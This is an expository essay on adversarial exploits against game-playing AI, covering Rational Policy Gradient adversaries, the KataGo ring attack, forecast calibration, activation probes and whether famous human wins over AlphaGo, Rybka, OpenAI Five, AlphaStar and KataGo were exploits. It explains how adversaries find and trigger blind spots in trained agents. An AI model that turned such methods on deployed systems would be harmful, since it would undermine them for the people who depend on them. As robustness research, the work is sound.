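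One way to rule out sabotage is to require that the adversary be rational, meaning that its behaviour is a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose two cooks score 1 if they both walk clockwise around the kitchen or both walk anticlockwise, and 0 if they get in each other's way. One cook can also knock over the soup, which takes a point from both of them. An unrestricted adversary always does this, but a rational one can't, because it is never the best response to any partner. If the victim always walks clockwise, however, a rational adversary may still walk anticlockwise, because that would be right with a partner who did the same. The victim then scores 0, although it could have averaged 0.5 with either kind of rational partner by choosing its direction at random.

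Rational Policy Gradient builds this requirement into training by adding a temporary partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains mainly to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning steps, and learns to behave so that those steps make the adversary a bad partner for the victim. The adversary also practises a little with the victim, so that the two don't fail merely because they have never played together. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary with the victim.

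In a small Overcooked kitchen, one victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise, and the adversary went the other way. This failure reveals a specific flaw in the victim's play, which a low score with a partner who blocks the plates would not.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested several victims in a coin-collecting game where partners couldn't see each other. Every victim scored zero with an unrestricted adversary. A victim trained by self-play, which had scored 0.98 in training, scored 0.96 with the basic rational adversary but 0.16 with a version that searches for partners with whom a newly trained player does well but the victim does badly. That version, whose training effectively includes a substitution test, exposed a weakness that the basic one did not.

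The method doesn't guarantee a rational adversary, because the training may not converge. Even a partner that is rational in this sense can be one that nobody would ever meet. In chess and Go, requiring rationality has no effect, because an adversary that minimises the victim's score also maximises its own.

### Testing Wren

Suppose evaluators know only that Wren beat Drover in 90 of 100 games. They recruit some club players and two other programs, Heron and Tarn, which are both about as strong as Drover. Tarn's developers used Drover's training recipe, while Heron learned by a different method. The evaluators vary the openings and count draws as games Wren didn't win.

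| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original match | Wren beats Drover in 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| Third player | Wren beats club players in 2 of 20, losing the rest | 1–32% |
| Third player | Drover beats the same players in 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| New opponent | Wren beats Heron in 0 of 50 | 0–7% |
| New opponent | Wren beats Tarn in 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| Equal search | Wren beats Drover in 88 of 100 | 80–94% |
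| Substitution | Drover avoids defeat in 18 of 20 with a club player's move | 68–99% |
| Substitution | Drover avoids defeat in 1 of 20 with its own move | 0–25% |

The wins in the first three rows form a cycle. Heron's results help show which of the three is the anomaly, because a player really better than Drover should beat Heron fairly often. Wren searched ten times as many positions as Drover in the original match, but it does almost as well when both search the same number, so the extra search didn't win the games.

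In the substitution test, the evaluators take 20 games that Drover lost and return to the last position in each where it could still have saved the game. Club players choose one move for Drover there, and Drover plays the rest. That single move usually saves the game. The club players also choose moves in ordinary positions, without knowing which positions are critical, and those moves make Drover's results slightly worse. So the club players aren't generally better than Drover, and it is losing these games because of a particular kind of mistake.

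The chance that at least one of the eight intervals misses the true rate is up to one in three. This hardly matters for Drover, because the evidence against Wren doesn't depend on any close result.

Tarn's result is harder to interpret. One win in 20 could be a fluke or the first sign of a shared weakness, so the evaluators extend the match to 400 games. Wren wins 20 of them, which narrows the interval to between 3% and 8%. Wren loses to club players and should win almost no games against Tarn, so Tarn probably has some weakness that Wren can reach. But Tarn may fall for the trap only in rare positions, or it may be as vulnerable as Drover but choose different moves on the way there. More games between Wren and Tarn would measure the 5% win rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. For that, the evaluators would need a new adversary trained against Tarn, or a person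 who understands the trap and can adapt it.

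## What do the loser's own predictions reveal?

KataGo and similar programs estimate their chance of winning before every move, so evaluators can go back through a lost game and see how long that estimate stayed high, which the result alone doesn't show. An estimate that stays high until the game is lost suggests a miscalculation, but ordinary defeats can produce the same pattern.

### Scoring a forecast

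A useful score should punish a confident mistake more than a cautious one. The usual choice is log loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. If an agent gives itself a probability p of winning, then

log loss = −ln(p) if it wins, or −ln(1 − p) if it loses

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

| Forecast chance of winning | Log loss after a win | Log loss after a defeat |
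|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A player that forecasts a 99% chance of winning and loses scores five times as badly as one that forecasts 60% and loses. But high confidence improves the score if it is accurate. A player that forecasts 99% in 100 games and wins 99 of them averages a penalty of 0.06. If it wins only 60, it averages 1.85, and it would have averaged 0.67 by forecasting 60%. On average, a player scores best by forecasting its true chance of winning.

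### KataGo's forecasts in lost games

Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost to the ring adversary, it usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The forecast then fell sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's average log loss in these games stayed above its self-play level until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. Play often continues long after the capture.

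Looking only at lost games would make even a good forecaster seem overconfident, but this hardly matters here because the adversary won over 95% of games at this setting.

In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's forecast swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players kept recapturing a single stone. The adversary's forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident. KataGo's network learned to predict games between copies of KataGo, while the adversary's learned to predict games against KataGo. The adversary's forecast of a win can therefore be correct in a position that any decent player would defend, because KataGo won't defend it. Its steadier forecasts don't show that it evaluates Go positions better.

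KataGo's high log loss also needs careful reading, because it compares the forecast with the result of the game. In the game that Kellin Pelrine analysed, KataGo could still save its ring and win until move 189. A very high forecast of winning at move 100 was a reasonable judgement of the position, but a bad prediction of what KataGo would do next. KataGo was also wrong about the position only after its last chance to save the ring. Even at ten million visits, the capture was then only about eight moves away on average, so KataGo may misjudge the board for a much shorter time than the log loss suggests.

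In 250 games against the adversary that tricks it into passing early, KataGo without search always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three games (1.2%). Its average log loss was therefore at least 5.2, while a constant forecast of 1.2% would have scored about 0.07. KataGo expected to win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary forecast a win 98.6% of the time and won 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to predict these games. KataGo would have been right to expect a win under human scoring, though, so its log loss depends on which rules decide the result.

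Timbers and colleagues saw a similar failure in their copy of AlphaZero, which also lost because of how the computer scored the final board. Until the end, the program predicted that it would win. Its network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until very late, and then rated the pass as a certain win, with a value of 1.0. In one case, further search lowered the value to 0.23, but the pass had already collected so many visits that the program played it anyway.

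In programs like these, a false value prediction leads directly to bad moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that replacing AlphaZero's value prediction with a random function would make its play almost random, while replacing its policy with equal probabilities for every move would weaken it only somewhat.

### Changing a single stone

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring causes the false forecast by comparing nearly identical positions with and without one. They broke the ring in one pair by changing the colour of a single stone, and in another by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. The changes didn't affect who was winning, which groups were safe or what the best move was. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. At least one evaluation in each pair must be badly wrong, and the ring is the obvious reason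 for the difference.

The researchers then looked inside the network, which processes the board in about 40 successive layers. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each of which holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. When the researchers broke the ring, the activations in two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change.

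The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. They also stood out, more faintly, in a third pair of positions where the ring was safe, so they seem to respond to the ring's shape as well as the danger. They did not stand out in a control where the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

These findings are still far from an explanation. Layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error, since the older and newer networks already differ strongly around layer 21. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these channels may not be the root cause. A stronger test would be to change the channels directly and check whether the forecast improves. David Wu's idea that the network counts a ring's liberties several times would fit the findings, but so would other explanations.

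KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision transformer, which is built differently, is vulnerable to the same attack, so they concluded that convolution was not the cause. They suspect self-play but haven't shown that it is responsible.

Paired positions are useful even without an explanation of the mechanism. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a study of a program for competitive Pokémon battles, uses pairs in which changing one fact, such as which Pokémon is faster, turns a certain win into a certain loss. A good forecast should change sharply between the two positions, whereas KataGo's should stay the same when somebody breaks a harmless ring. In a separate mid-game test, the study checked how forecasts responded to Tailwind, a move that speeds up a player's whole team. The forecasts of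 several earlier networks moved only 15% to 27% as much as the values calculated by search.

### Hiding the opponent

Some agents learn a value prediction during training but don't use it to choose moves afterwards. A wrong prediction can't explain a bad move by such an agent, so evaluators need another way to find out what misled it. Gleave and colleagues did this in simulated robot games by changing what the victim could see.

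The game with a runner and a blocker gave the clearest result. The table shows how often the blocker won when the runner could see it and when the researchers hid its real position from the runner ("masked" the runner).

| Blocker | Runner sees it | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking hurts the runner against an ordinary blocker because the runner can no longer see whom to avoid. Against the adversary, the masked runner almost always wins, even though the adversary's policy and body are unchanged. The adversary must therefore have been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physical force.

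That alone doesn't make the win an exploit. A footballer's feint also works only on a goalkeeper who sees it, and feinting is part of playing well. This case differs because the adversary was lying on the ground and posed almost no threat. The runner could win nearly every game by ignoring it, as a competent player would have done.

The sumo results are less clear. A wrestler loses if it falls first, so the adversary couldn't lie down and instead knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. Kneeling is also a sensible way to avoid being pushed over, so it's harder to tell whether the adversary won through physical strength or by confusing its victim. Masking had a similar effect in the other games, but a weaker one than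 in the running game.

The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. The victim observes 15 numbers describing the position of a four-legged opponent, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues take this result as support for their idea that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could explain part of the difference.

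The researchers also recorded the activations in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the most unusual activations, but those produced by an opponent that moved at random were almost as unusual. The random opponent won less than 1% of the running games, so unusual activations don't by themselves make the victim lose. An evaluator can still use them as a sign that the victim is in an unfamiliar situation.

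In Go, nobody can hide the opponent's stones without changing the game itself. Changing one unimportant stone is the closest equivalent.

### When is overconfidence evidence of an exploit?

A single loss after a confident forecast doesn't prove that a program has a flaw. A perfectly calibrated program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning in each of 10,000 games should lose about 100 of them. Its forecast must collapse at some point in each of those losses, and someone who sees only those games could easily mistake bad luck for a flaw.

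Isolated false forecasts are easy to find in strong programs. Lan and colleagues also used their meaningless stones to attack forecasts, and counted an attack as successful if the forecast became wrong by at least 50 percentage points. One stone was enough in 99% of games for KataGo without search, and in 53% of a smaller set of games for KataGo with 50 visits. Without search, KataGo's forecasts were easier to upset than those of two much weaker programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so how easily a program's forecasts can be upset is a poor guide to how well it plays.

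Chess programs make such errors too. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found them without knowing the correct evaluation of any position. Rotating or reflecting a chessboard without pawns or castling can't change who should win, so if a program evaluates the two boards differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, on 200,000 such positions. On its scale from −1 to 1, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In other tests, searching eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

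Such errors show that a program is fallible, but not that anyone beat it by exploiting a particular fallibility.

A program can be repeatedly overconfident even when its opponent isn't exploiting it. If it learned its forecasts from self-play, it will overestimate its chances against a better player, because it has learned only from games between equals. Suppose Drover also plays Osprey, which is simply better at chess. The evaluators collect positions in which Drover forecasts a 90% chance of winning and sort them by whether Drover's bishop is trapped in the corner.

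| Drover's opponent | Positions | Wins forecast | Actual wins | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 980 ordinary | 882 | 898 | 0.29 |
| Itself | 20 with the bishop trapped | 18 | 2 | 2.08 |
| Osprey | 100 ordinary | 90 | 70 | 0.76 |
| Wren | 100 with the bishop trapped | 90 | 10 | 2.08 |

Drover is overconfident against both Osprey and Wren. Against Osprey, the error appears in ordinary positions, as it should if Osprey just plays better. Against Wren, it appears in one recognisable class of positions, which Drover misjudges just as badly in games against itself. The trapped bishop therefore explains Wren's wins better than any general skill does.

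This argument depends on the second row, which self-play may not always provide. KataGo's ordinary games contain very few rings. Even if evaluators started games from ring positions, a copy of KataGo might fail to capture the ring, and the false forecast would then match the result. It is safer to have a player who understands the weakness finish the game.

### When an agent gives no forecast

Some programs don't display their value predictions, but evaluators can roughly infer them from the programs' actions. In one of Pelrine's wins against JBXKata005, the program's ring was trapped by move 189, but the program didn't resign until move 237. A late resignation suggests that the program still predicted a win, although its operator may have set it to resign late.

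Evaluators can also use a stronger program to grade the agent's moves. Lan and colleagues used KataGo, but the stones they added to fool the program under test sometimes fooled KataGo too. They therefore made KataGo evaluate the move that had been best before they added the stones. This often helped KataGo identify the right move, and evaluators can do the same with a saving move that a human has found.

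Evaluators can also expose a weakness without forecasts or an adversary by having the agent play both sides of a position that should be easy to win. Wang and colleagues built a Go position in which Black can always win by following a simple rule for connecting its groups. KataGo lost as Black in 40% of its games against itself.

Evaluators can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) similarly checked whether models' confident beliefs were correct when they made captures in a game with hidden information. But a model's stated confidence may be badly calibrated even in normal play. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated household tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate was about 42 percentage points. A gap that large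 would make it hard to notice any extra overconfidence caused by an adversary.

Training that rewarded accurate forecasts reduced the gap to between 5 and 12 points. But it also changed the model, so an evaluator explaining an earlier defeat would first have to check that the retrained model still loses in the same way.

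## Which human victories over game programs were outplaying, and which were exploits?

The best-known human victories over game programs came in public games that nobody repeated under controlled conditions. For most of these games, only fragments of the program's forecasts are public. The moves and playing conditions still allow a provisional classification. A win looks like an exploit if the human aimed for a kind of position that the program evaluated incorrectly but a competent player would have handled.

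### A blocked chessboard

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess program, in an online blitz game. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, which lasted 271 moves, so Nakamura averaged less than a second per move.

He locked the pawns so that neither side could easily make progress. He also let Rybka win material, which its evaluation function counted as a clear advantage even though it was of little use in a blocked position. Then he moved his pieces back and forth and waited.

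A chess player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program Rybka rated a draw at zero and its own position against Nakamura well above zero. Once the draw was within reach of its search, it would choose a pawn move rated at, say, +0.8, even if that move actually opened the board for its opponent. Rybka did roughly this, and Nakamura broke through and won.

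This was an exploit. Players who specialised in beating computers had used blocked positions for years, so this kind of error was already known, and Nakamura steered towards it. A club player in Rybka's place could have kept shuffling pieces and accepted the draw. More thinking time would probably not have saved Rybka, because it would have found the draw sooner but still rated it below the pawn move. Keeping a position closed at that speed takes skill, but against a strong human the same plan would probably have earned Nakamura a draw at best.

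### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, played five games on even terms against DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, plus some extra time. Lee lost the first three and won the fourth.

In that game he took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, which he had to break up to win. At move 78 he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the middle of the framework, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79, when AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that even amateurs could recognise as bad, and eventually resigned. Those moves came after the estimate had fallen, so they can't have been the original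 cause of the loss, though they made it look like a breakdown.

Commentators called move 78 divine. Later analysis, some of it with stronger programs, suggests that the best reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead. This doesn't make the win an exploit. Lee was behind, and a player in that position does well to choose the move that is hardest to answer, even if a perfect opponent could refute it. The professionals commenting on the game didn't quickly find a refutation either, so a competent player might also have made AlphaGo's mistake.

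AlphaGo's false forecast lasted for about eight moves, which is a stronger reason to suspect an exploit. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, later called such persistent misjudgements "delusions", which suggests that this wasn't an isolated accident. Lee may also have sensed something about AlphaGo's style during his three defeats. But he had no copy of the program to practise against and no way of knowing which positions it would misjudge. Fortune's *korean player beats alphago* (2016) reported that Hassabis expected the loss to help his team identify weaknesses, so DeepMind had not yet worked out what went wrong. Lee lost the fifth game. On this evidence, he outplayed AlphaGo in a difficult position, with some help from a flaw that he could not have targeted precisely.

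### The public against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot for a simplified one-on-one version, and it beat several leading professionals at the game's biggest tournament. Dozens of other players at the event then beat the bot.

OpenAI described three methods that beat the bot. Each side in Dota has computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy's tower in waves. Some players got the bot's soldiers to chase them around the map, which left the players' own soldiers free to wear down the bot's tower. Others bought two cheap items that gave them a speed advantage, and killed the bot early. A few very good players simply landed several difficult attacks in quick succession at the start.

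These wins came against the same bot in the same week, but they should be classified differently. Leading the soldiers away is a clear exploit, since it takes little skill and a human opponent would soon respond to it. Landing the difficult attacks is good play. Buying the cheap items falls in between, because choosing items is part of the game, but the bot had learned by playing itself and had probably rarely faced that purchase.

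By 2019 OpenAI had a program, OpenAI Five, that controlled a whole team. In April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days in an event called the Arena. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which ruled out many strategies. OpenAI counted 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five lost 42 of them (0.6%), to 29 teams.

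One team won ten games in a row. A team with a 0.6% chance of winning each game would almost never do that, so this team had found something that worked. The other 28 winning teams shared at most 32 victories, so at least 24 of them won only once, some perhaps by luck.

By players' accounts, the teams with repeated wins avoided the group fights OpenAI Five excelled at. They spread out, attacked undefended buildings and retreated when the bots came for them. Human teams also use this strategy against each other, so it isn't an exploit in itself. But OG, which had just lost to the program, would presumably beat almost any team from the public. If OG would also have beaten the team with the ten wins, then that team beat the program, the program beat OG, and OG would beat that team. In that case, the program's failure to adapt explains the ten wins better than the team's general strength does.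 However, OG had played only two games, while the public had days to experiment against a program that didn't change. With the same opportunity, OG might have found the strategy too.

A program can also lose without misjudging anything. In a 2018 demonstration, spectators picked an unsuitable set of characters for OpenAI Five. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game started, and it lost.

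### MaNa and the flying transport

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 in December 2018. MaNa won a single rematch game, broadcast live in January 2019.

DeepMind had changed the program after the first five games, in which AlphaStar could view every visible part of the map at once. The new version had to move a camera, as humans do, and had trained for only seven days. AlphaStar came from a league of agents that trained against one another, and MaNa faced a different agent in each game, so he couldn't study the new one beforehand.

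MaNa loaded a few strong ground units into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned nearly its whole army around to deal with them. When the army arrived, MaNa lifted his units out, and as soon as it left, he brought them back. AlphaStar's army spent several minutes walking back and forth while MaNa built a stronger one and won the game with it.

Raids of this kind delay human opponents too, and MaNa carried them out very well. But after the second or third raid, a competent player would leave a few units at home or build something that could shoot down the transport. AlphaStar kept making the same mistake, and MaNa noticed and kept provoking it. This is best described as an exploit that a skilled player discovered during the game. It is less certain that AlphaStar agents in general had this weakness, because all the repetitions come from one game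 against one hurriedly trained agent. The camera may also have contributed, since an agent that can't see its whole territory at once has more trouble dividing its attention.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones before KataGo, as White, made its first move. White also received only half a point for moving second, far less than usual. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, valued the whole advantage at about 18 to 18.5 points.

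Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). This modest hardware was probably enough for tens of thousands of visits per move, and Wang and colleagues judged KataGo superhuman at a little over 128 visits.

| Game | Result | Points Shin lost from a starting lead of 18.5 |
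|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | All of them and more |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

Shin said afterwards that KataGo's third move in the first game surprised him so much that he felt like asking for a restart. He played cautiously, and his lead shrank. A slightly wrong push at move 90 then forced him to try to kill a white group in the centre, and the attack failed. The rules allowed players to resign only if they were at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group, so he played on until his stones in the lower left died.

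Shin changed his plan for the second game. He had started with a large lead, and every unsettled part of the board gave KataGo a chance to reduce it. Suppose there are ten such areas and Shin can expect to lose 2.5 points in each one he fights for. If he fights for all ten, he loses 25 points, more than his lead. But if he settles six of them immediately, giving up one point in each, and fights only for the other four, he loses 16 and wins narrowly. Morse describes this as using up his lead to simplify the game.

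Shin opened the second game with the "flying knife", a long and complicated corner sequence. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible before the real contest began. Morse adds that Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo itself. KataGo still started a fight in the middle game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing. He found the right moves and then played the endgame accurately.

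The third game contained hardly any fighting. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a contest over territory. Shin began an attack at move 80, used it to build a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and then protected his lead.

### Was it an exploit?

KataGo's forecasts count against that interpretation. 观察者网 reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of the third game. In the ring games, KataGo's forecasts showed it as almost certain to win until shortly before it lost. Against Shin, it began in a position that any version of KataGo would have rated as nearly lost, and it lost two of the three games. If its own forecast gave Shin 99% each time, that forecast was wrong only in the first game, which KataGo won. It was wrong there because a forecast learned from self-play assumes that Black will play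 the rest of the game as well as KataGo would.

Shin's strategy also doesn't rely on a particular error. Simplifying the position is sensible for anyone leading against a stronger opponent, and it would work just as well against a strong human. The flying knife shows good preparation, and memorising a correct sequence is an ordinary part of playing Go well.

Shin may have benefited from one limitation of the program. KataGo has a setting for handicap games. Morse explains that it comes from training games between copies that searched to different depths, in which the deeper searcher learned to choose aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Morse believes the organisers left this setting off. Without it, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, so it does little to provoke the mistakes that even a very good human makes. According to Live in the Future's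 *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, Shin made a similar point after the match, telling *The Korea Economic Daily* that AI's weakness is being too perfect, since it avoids long-shot gambits even when it is behind.

But this is a failure to exploit Shin, not a weakness that Shin exploited. Equilibrium play in poker has the same limitation. KataGo would probably be harder to beat at two stones with the handicap setting on, and Morse expects the organisers to switch it on next year.

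Shin's wins weren't outplaying either, if outplaying means playing better than the opponent. According to the table, KataGo gained 14 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, so it played better than he did in both games he won, but not by enough to overcome the handicap.

Morse points out that a loss of only 7 points would have left Shin roughly level in a game with no handicap stone and no compensation for White, where Black starts about 7.5 points ahead. Morse doesn't really believe Shin would do so well, and there is good reason for doubt, because Shin gave up points to keep the game simple and would have had far fewer to give up with such a small lead. Live in the Future goes further and treats the shrinking losses, from over 18 points to 13.5 and then 7 by its slightly different count, as a sign that the gap between Shin and KataGo depends on his style. That may be true,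 but Shin also had two more games' experience by the end, KataGo had opened the first game very strangely, and three results are too few to separate these explanations.

The match is some evidence of Shin's strength. The Chinese program FineArt often gives professionals two stones in casual online games, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. So Shin probably did better than a typical professional would have, although five hours of thinking time is much more than the minute per move that players get online. 羊城晚报 reports that he had done worse in practice, never beating an AI with two stones before the match and standing a chance only with three.

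Shin told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he did not think he had beaten the AI, but was now confident that humans could narrow the gap. He had chosen the two-stone handicap himself and still considered an even game too difficult. He wants to try again on less favourable terms, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

### Did rings play any part?

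The match conditions that newspapers describe cover the handicap, the clocks, resignation, and whether KataGo could calculate during Shin's time. None forbids or mentions ring-shaped groups. Accounts of Shin's preparation describe practice games with two and three handicap stones, his opening plans, and his decision to avoid fights.

When Lantz asked whether the weakness that Wang and colleagues found had contributed, Morse replied that it was "not at all part" of how Shin won. This is one teacher's judgement, but the scores are consistent with it. A player who captures a ring usually wins by a huge margin, whereas Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points after long contests over territory.

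Morse thinks Shin could have tried the ring attack but that it would have been "lame", because anyone can do it and people wanted to see him play real Go. Morse also says the attack no longer works against KataGo. Shin never tried it, so the match doesn't show whether it still works.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who carried out the ring attack by hand, had beaten it years earlier without a handicap. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says more carefully that Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he had a two-stone handicap.

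The size of a handicap indicates the winner's skill only when the winner is playing ordinary Go. Pelrine gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won, while Shin, a far better player, needed two stones in his favour. If both handicaps measured skill, Pelrine would be eleven stones stronger than Shin.

### Ke Jie on playing like a fool

A month after Shin's match, the Chinese player Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, described the ring attack, or something very like it, in a livestream. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports him saying that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He said that they play messy, foolish-looking moves and the program follows along, slowly losing even when it starts with nine handicap stones. He added that these players win by finding a bug, not through real strength.

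His classification is right, and it is notable because he had good reason to enjoy a human victory. The nine stones match Pelrine's result. The word "bug" could mislead, though, because the fault is in what the network learned, not in the software around it.

The ring attack beats KataGo because its odd-looking moves lead to a specific position that the program evaluates incorrectly. The advice to play foolishly is incomplete, since KataGo easily beats beginners, whose moves are also messy.

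Ke Jie also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about this. He may be right, since several programs that learned by similar methods have the same weakness. But DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't check whether it misjudged rings. The attack can also fail against programs that do misjudge them, as it sometimes did when Pelrine tried it on Leela Zero.

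Ke Jie and Morse seem to disagree about whether the trick still works, but they could both be right. Ke Jie was talking about top programs in general and didn't name a version or show a game, while Morse meant the current KataGo.

### Few games, unequal conditions and no controls

A public match usually has too few games to measure anyone's chances. These are the Clopper–Pearson intervals for the human side:

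| Match | Human wins | 95% interval for the human's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee against AlphaGo | 1 of 5 | 0.5–72% |
| MaNa against the camera version of AlphaStar | 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
| Shin against KataGo, with two stones | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| The public against OpenAI Five | 42 of 7,257 | 0.4–0.8% |

Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because humans learn between games and so the games aren't independent. Shin changed his plan for the second game because of the first, so his three results don't reflect a single fixed win rate. In the Arena, some teams played many times and could copy each other's methods, so the last row is less precise than it looks. It also averages over thousands of teams, which hides the one that won ten in a row.

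The table leaves out Nakamura's game because nobody can say how many attempts the win should be compared with. A player on a chess server can try the same trick many times and become known only for the game in which it worked.

The two sides also rarely play under equal conditions. Rybka had three minutes, AlphaStar had a new camera, and Shin had two stones and far more time than his opponent. Organisers often have good reasons for such conditions. An even match between Shin and KataGo, for example, would have been dull. But the result applies only under those conditions, and spectators may not know all of them. KataGo's third move in the first game was so unusual that Morse at first thought the handicap setting was on.

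Above all, these matches have no control, a second set of games that differs in only one respect. Testing whether avoiding fights helped Shin would require many games in which he avoided them and many in which he didn't, all with the same handicap and program settings. KataGo would also have to play with and without the handicap setting to show how much it matters.

Outsiders can't run such tests on AlphaGo or AlphaStar because DeepMind never released the programs. Anyone can download KataGo for free, and some spectators ran it during the second game. Their copies ran much longer searches than the official machine could manage and chose different moves in the middle-game fight, so KataGo probably played some inferior moves there, although Morse points out that it was behind throughout. Other professionals could now play KataGo from the same two-stone start, with the handicap setting on for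 half of the games. This would show how much the setting matters and how exceptional Shin's two wins were.

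## Does an exploit show that the loser never understood the game?

People who accept that the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with the ring attack still disagree about whether the program is superhuman and whether a player with such a weakness understands Go at all.

### Two meanings of "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the strict view. Its main evidence is that KataGo loses games from positions that even a weak human would easily have won. The post warns readers that they probably can't beat the program themselves, because the attack takes good general Go skills, and it compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

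*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an article on FAR AI's website, still calls exploitable Go programs superhuman. It concludes that a program can surpass the best professionals in typical situations but do worse than an amateur in certain others.

The two sides agree about how KataGo plays, but one judges it by its worst games and the other by its average. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack, said his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's developer, called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

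A program's average win rate depends on who its opponents are. Suppose 10,000 amateurs challenge KataGo, and only ten of them know the ring attack. If those ten win and everybody else loses, KataGo wins 99.9% of its games. If the other 9,990 then learn the attack well enough to win half the time, the unchanged program wins only about 50%. A good average therefore supports predictions only about opponents who play like the earlier ones. That is enough for a student who wants advice on an ordinary opening, but not for someone betting that KataGo will beat any challenger.

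The worst-case meaning has limits too. A program that fails this strict standard will still beat almost every amateur who doesn't know the trick. Tseng and colleagues informally describe their idea of human robustness as a program performing better at its worst than people do on average. This comparison also leaves out people's worst performance, which nobody has measured for expert Go players.

In Lantz's 2026 interview, Nate Morse called KataGo "100% superhuman" even though he knew about the ring attack. But he thought Shin Jin-seo was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves in all three games of their match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that a player can be very strong overall and still be weaker in some abilities than in others. The ring error is a failure of KataGo's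 stronger ability, because KataGo misjudges whether a group is safe.

### Counting liberties around a ring

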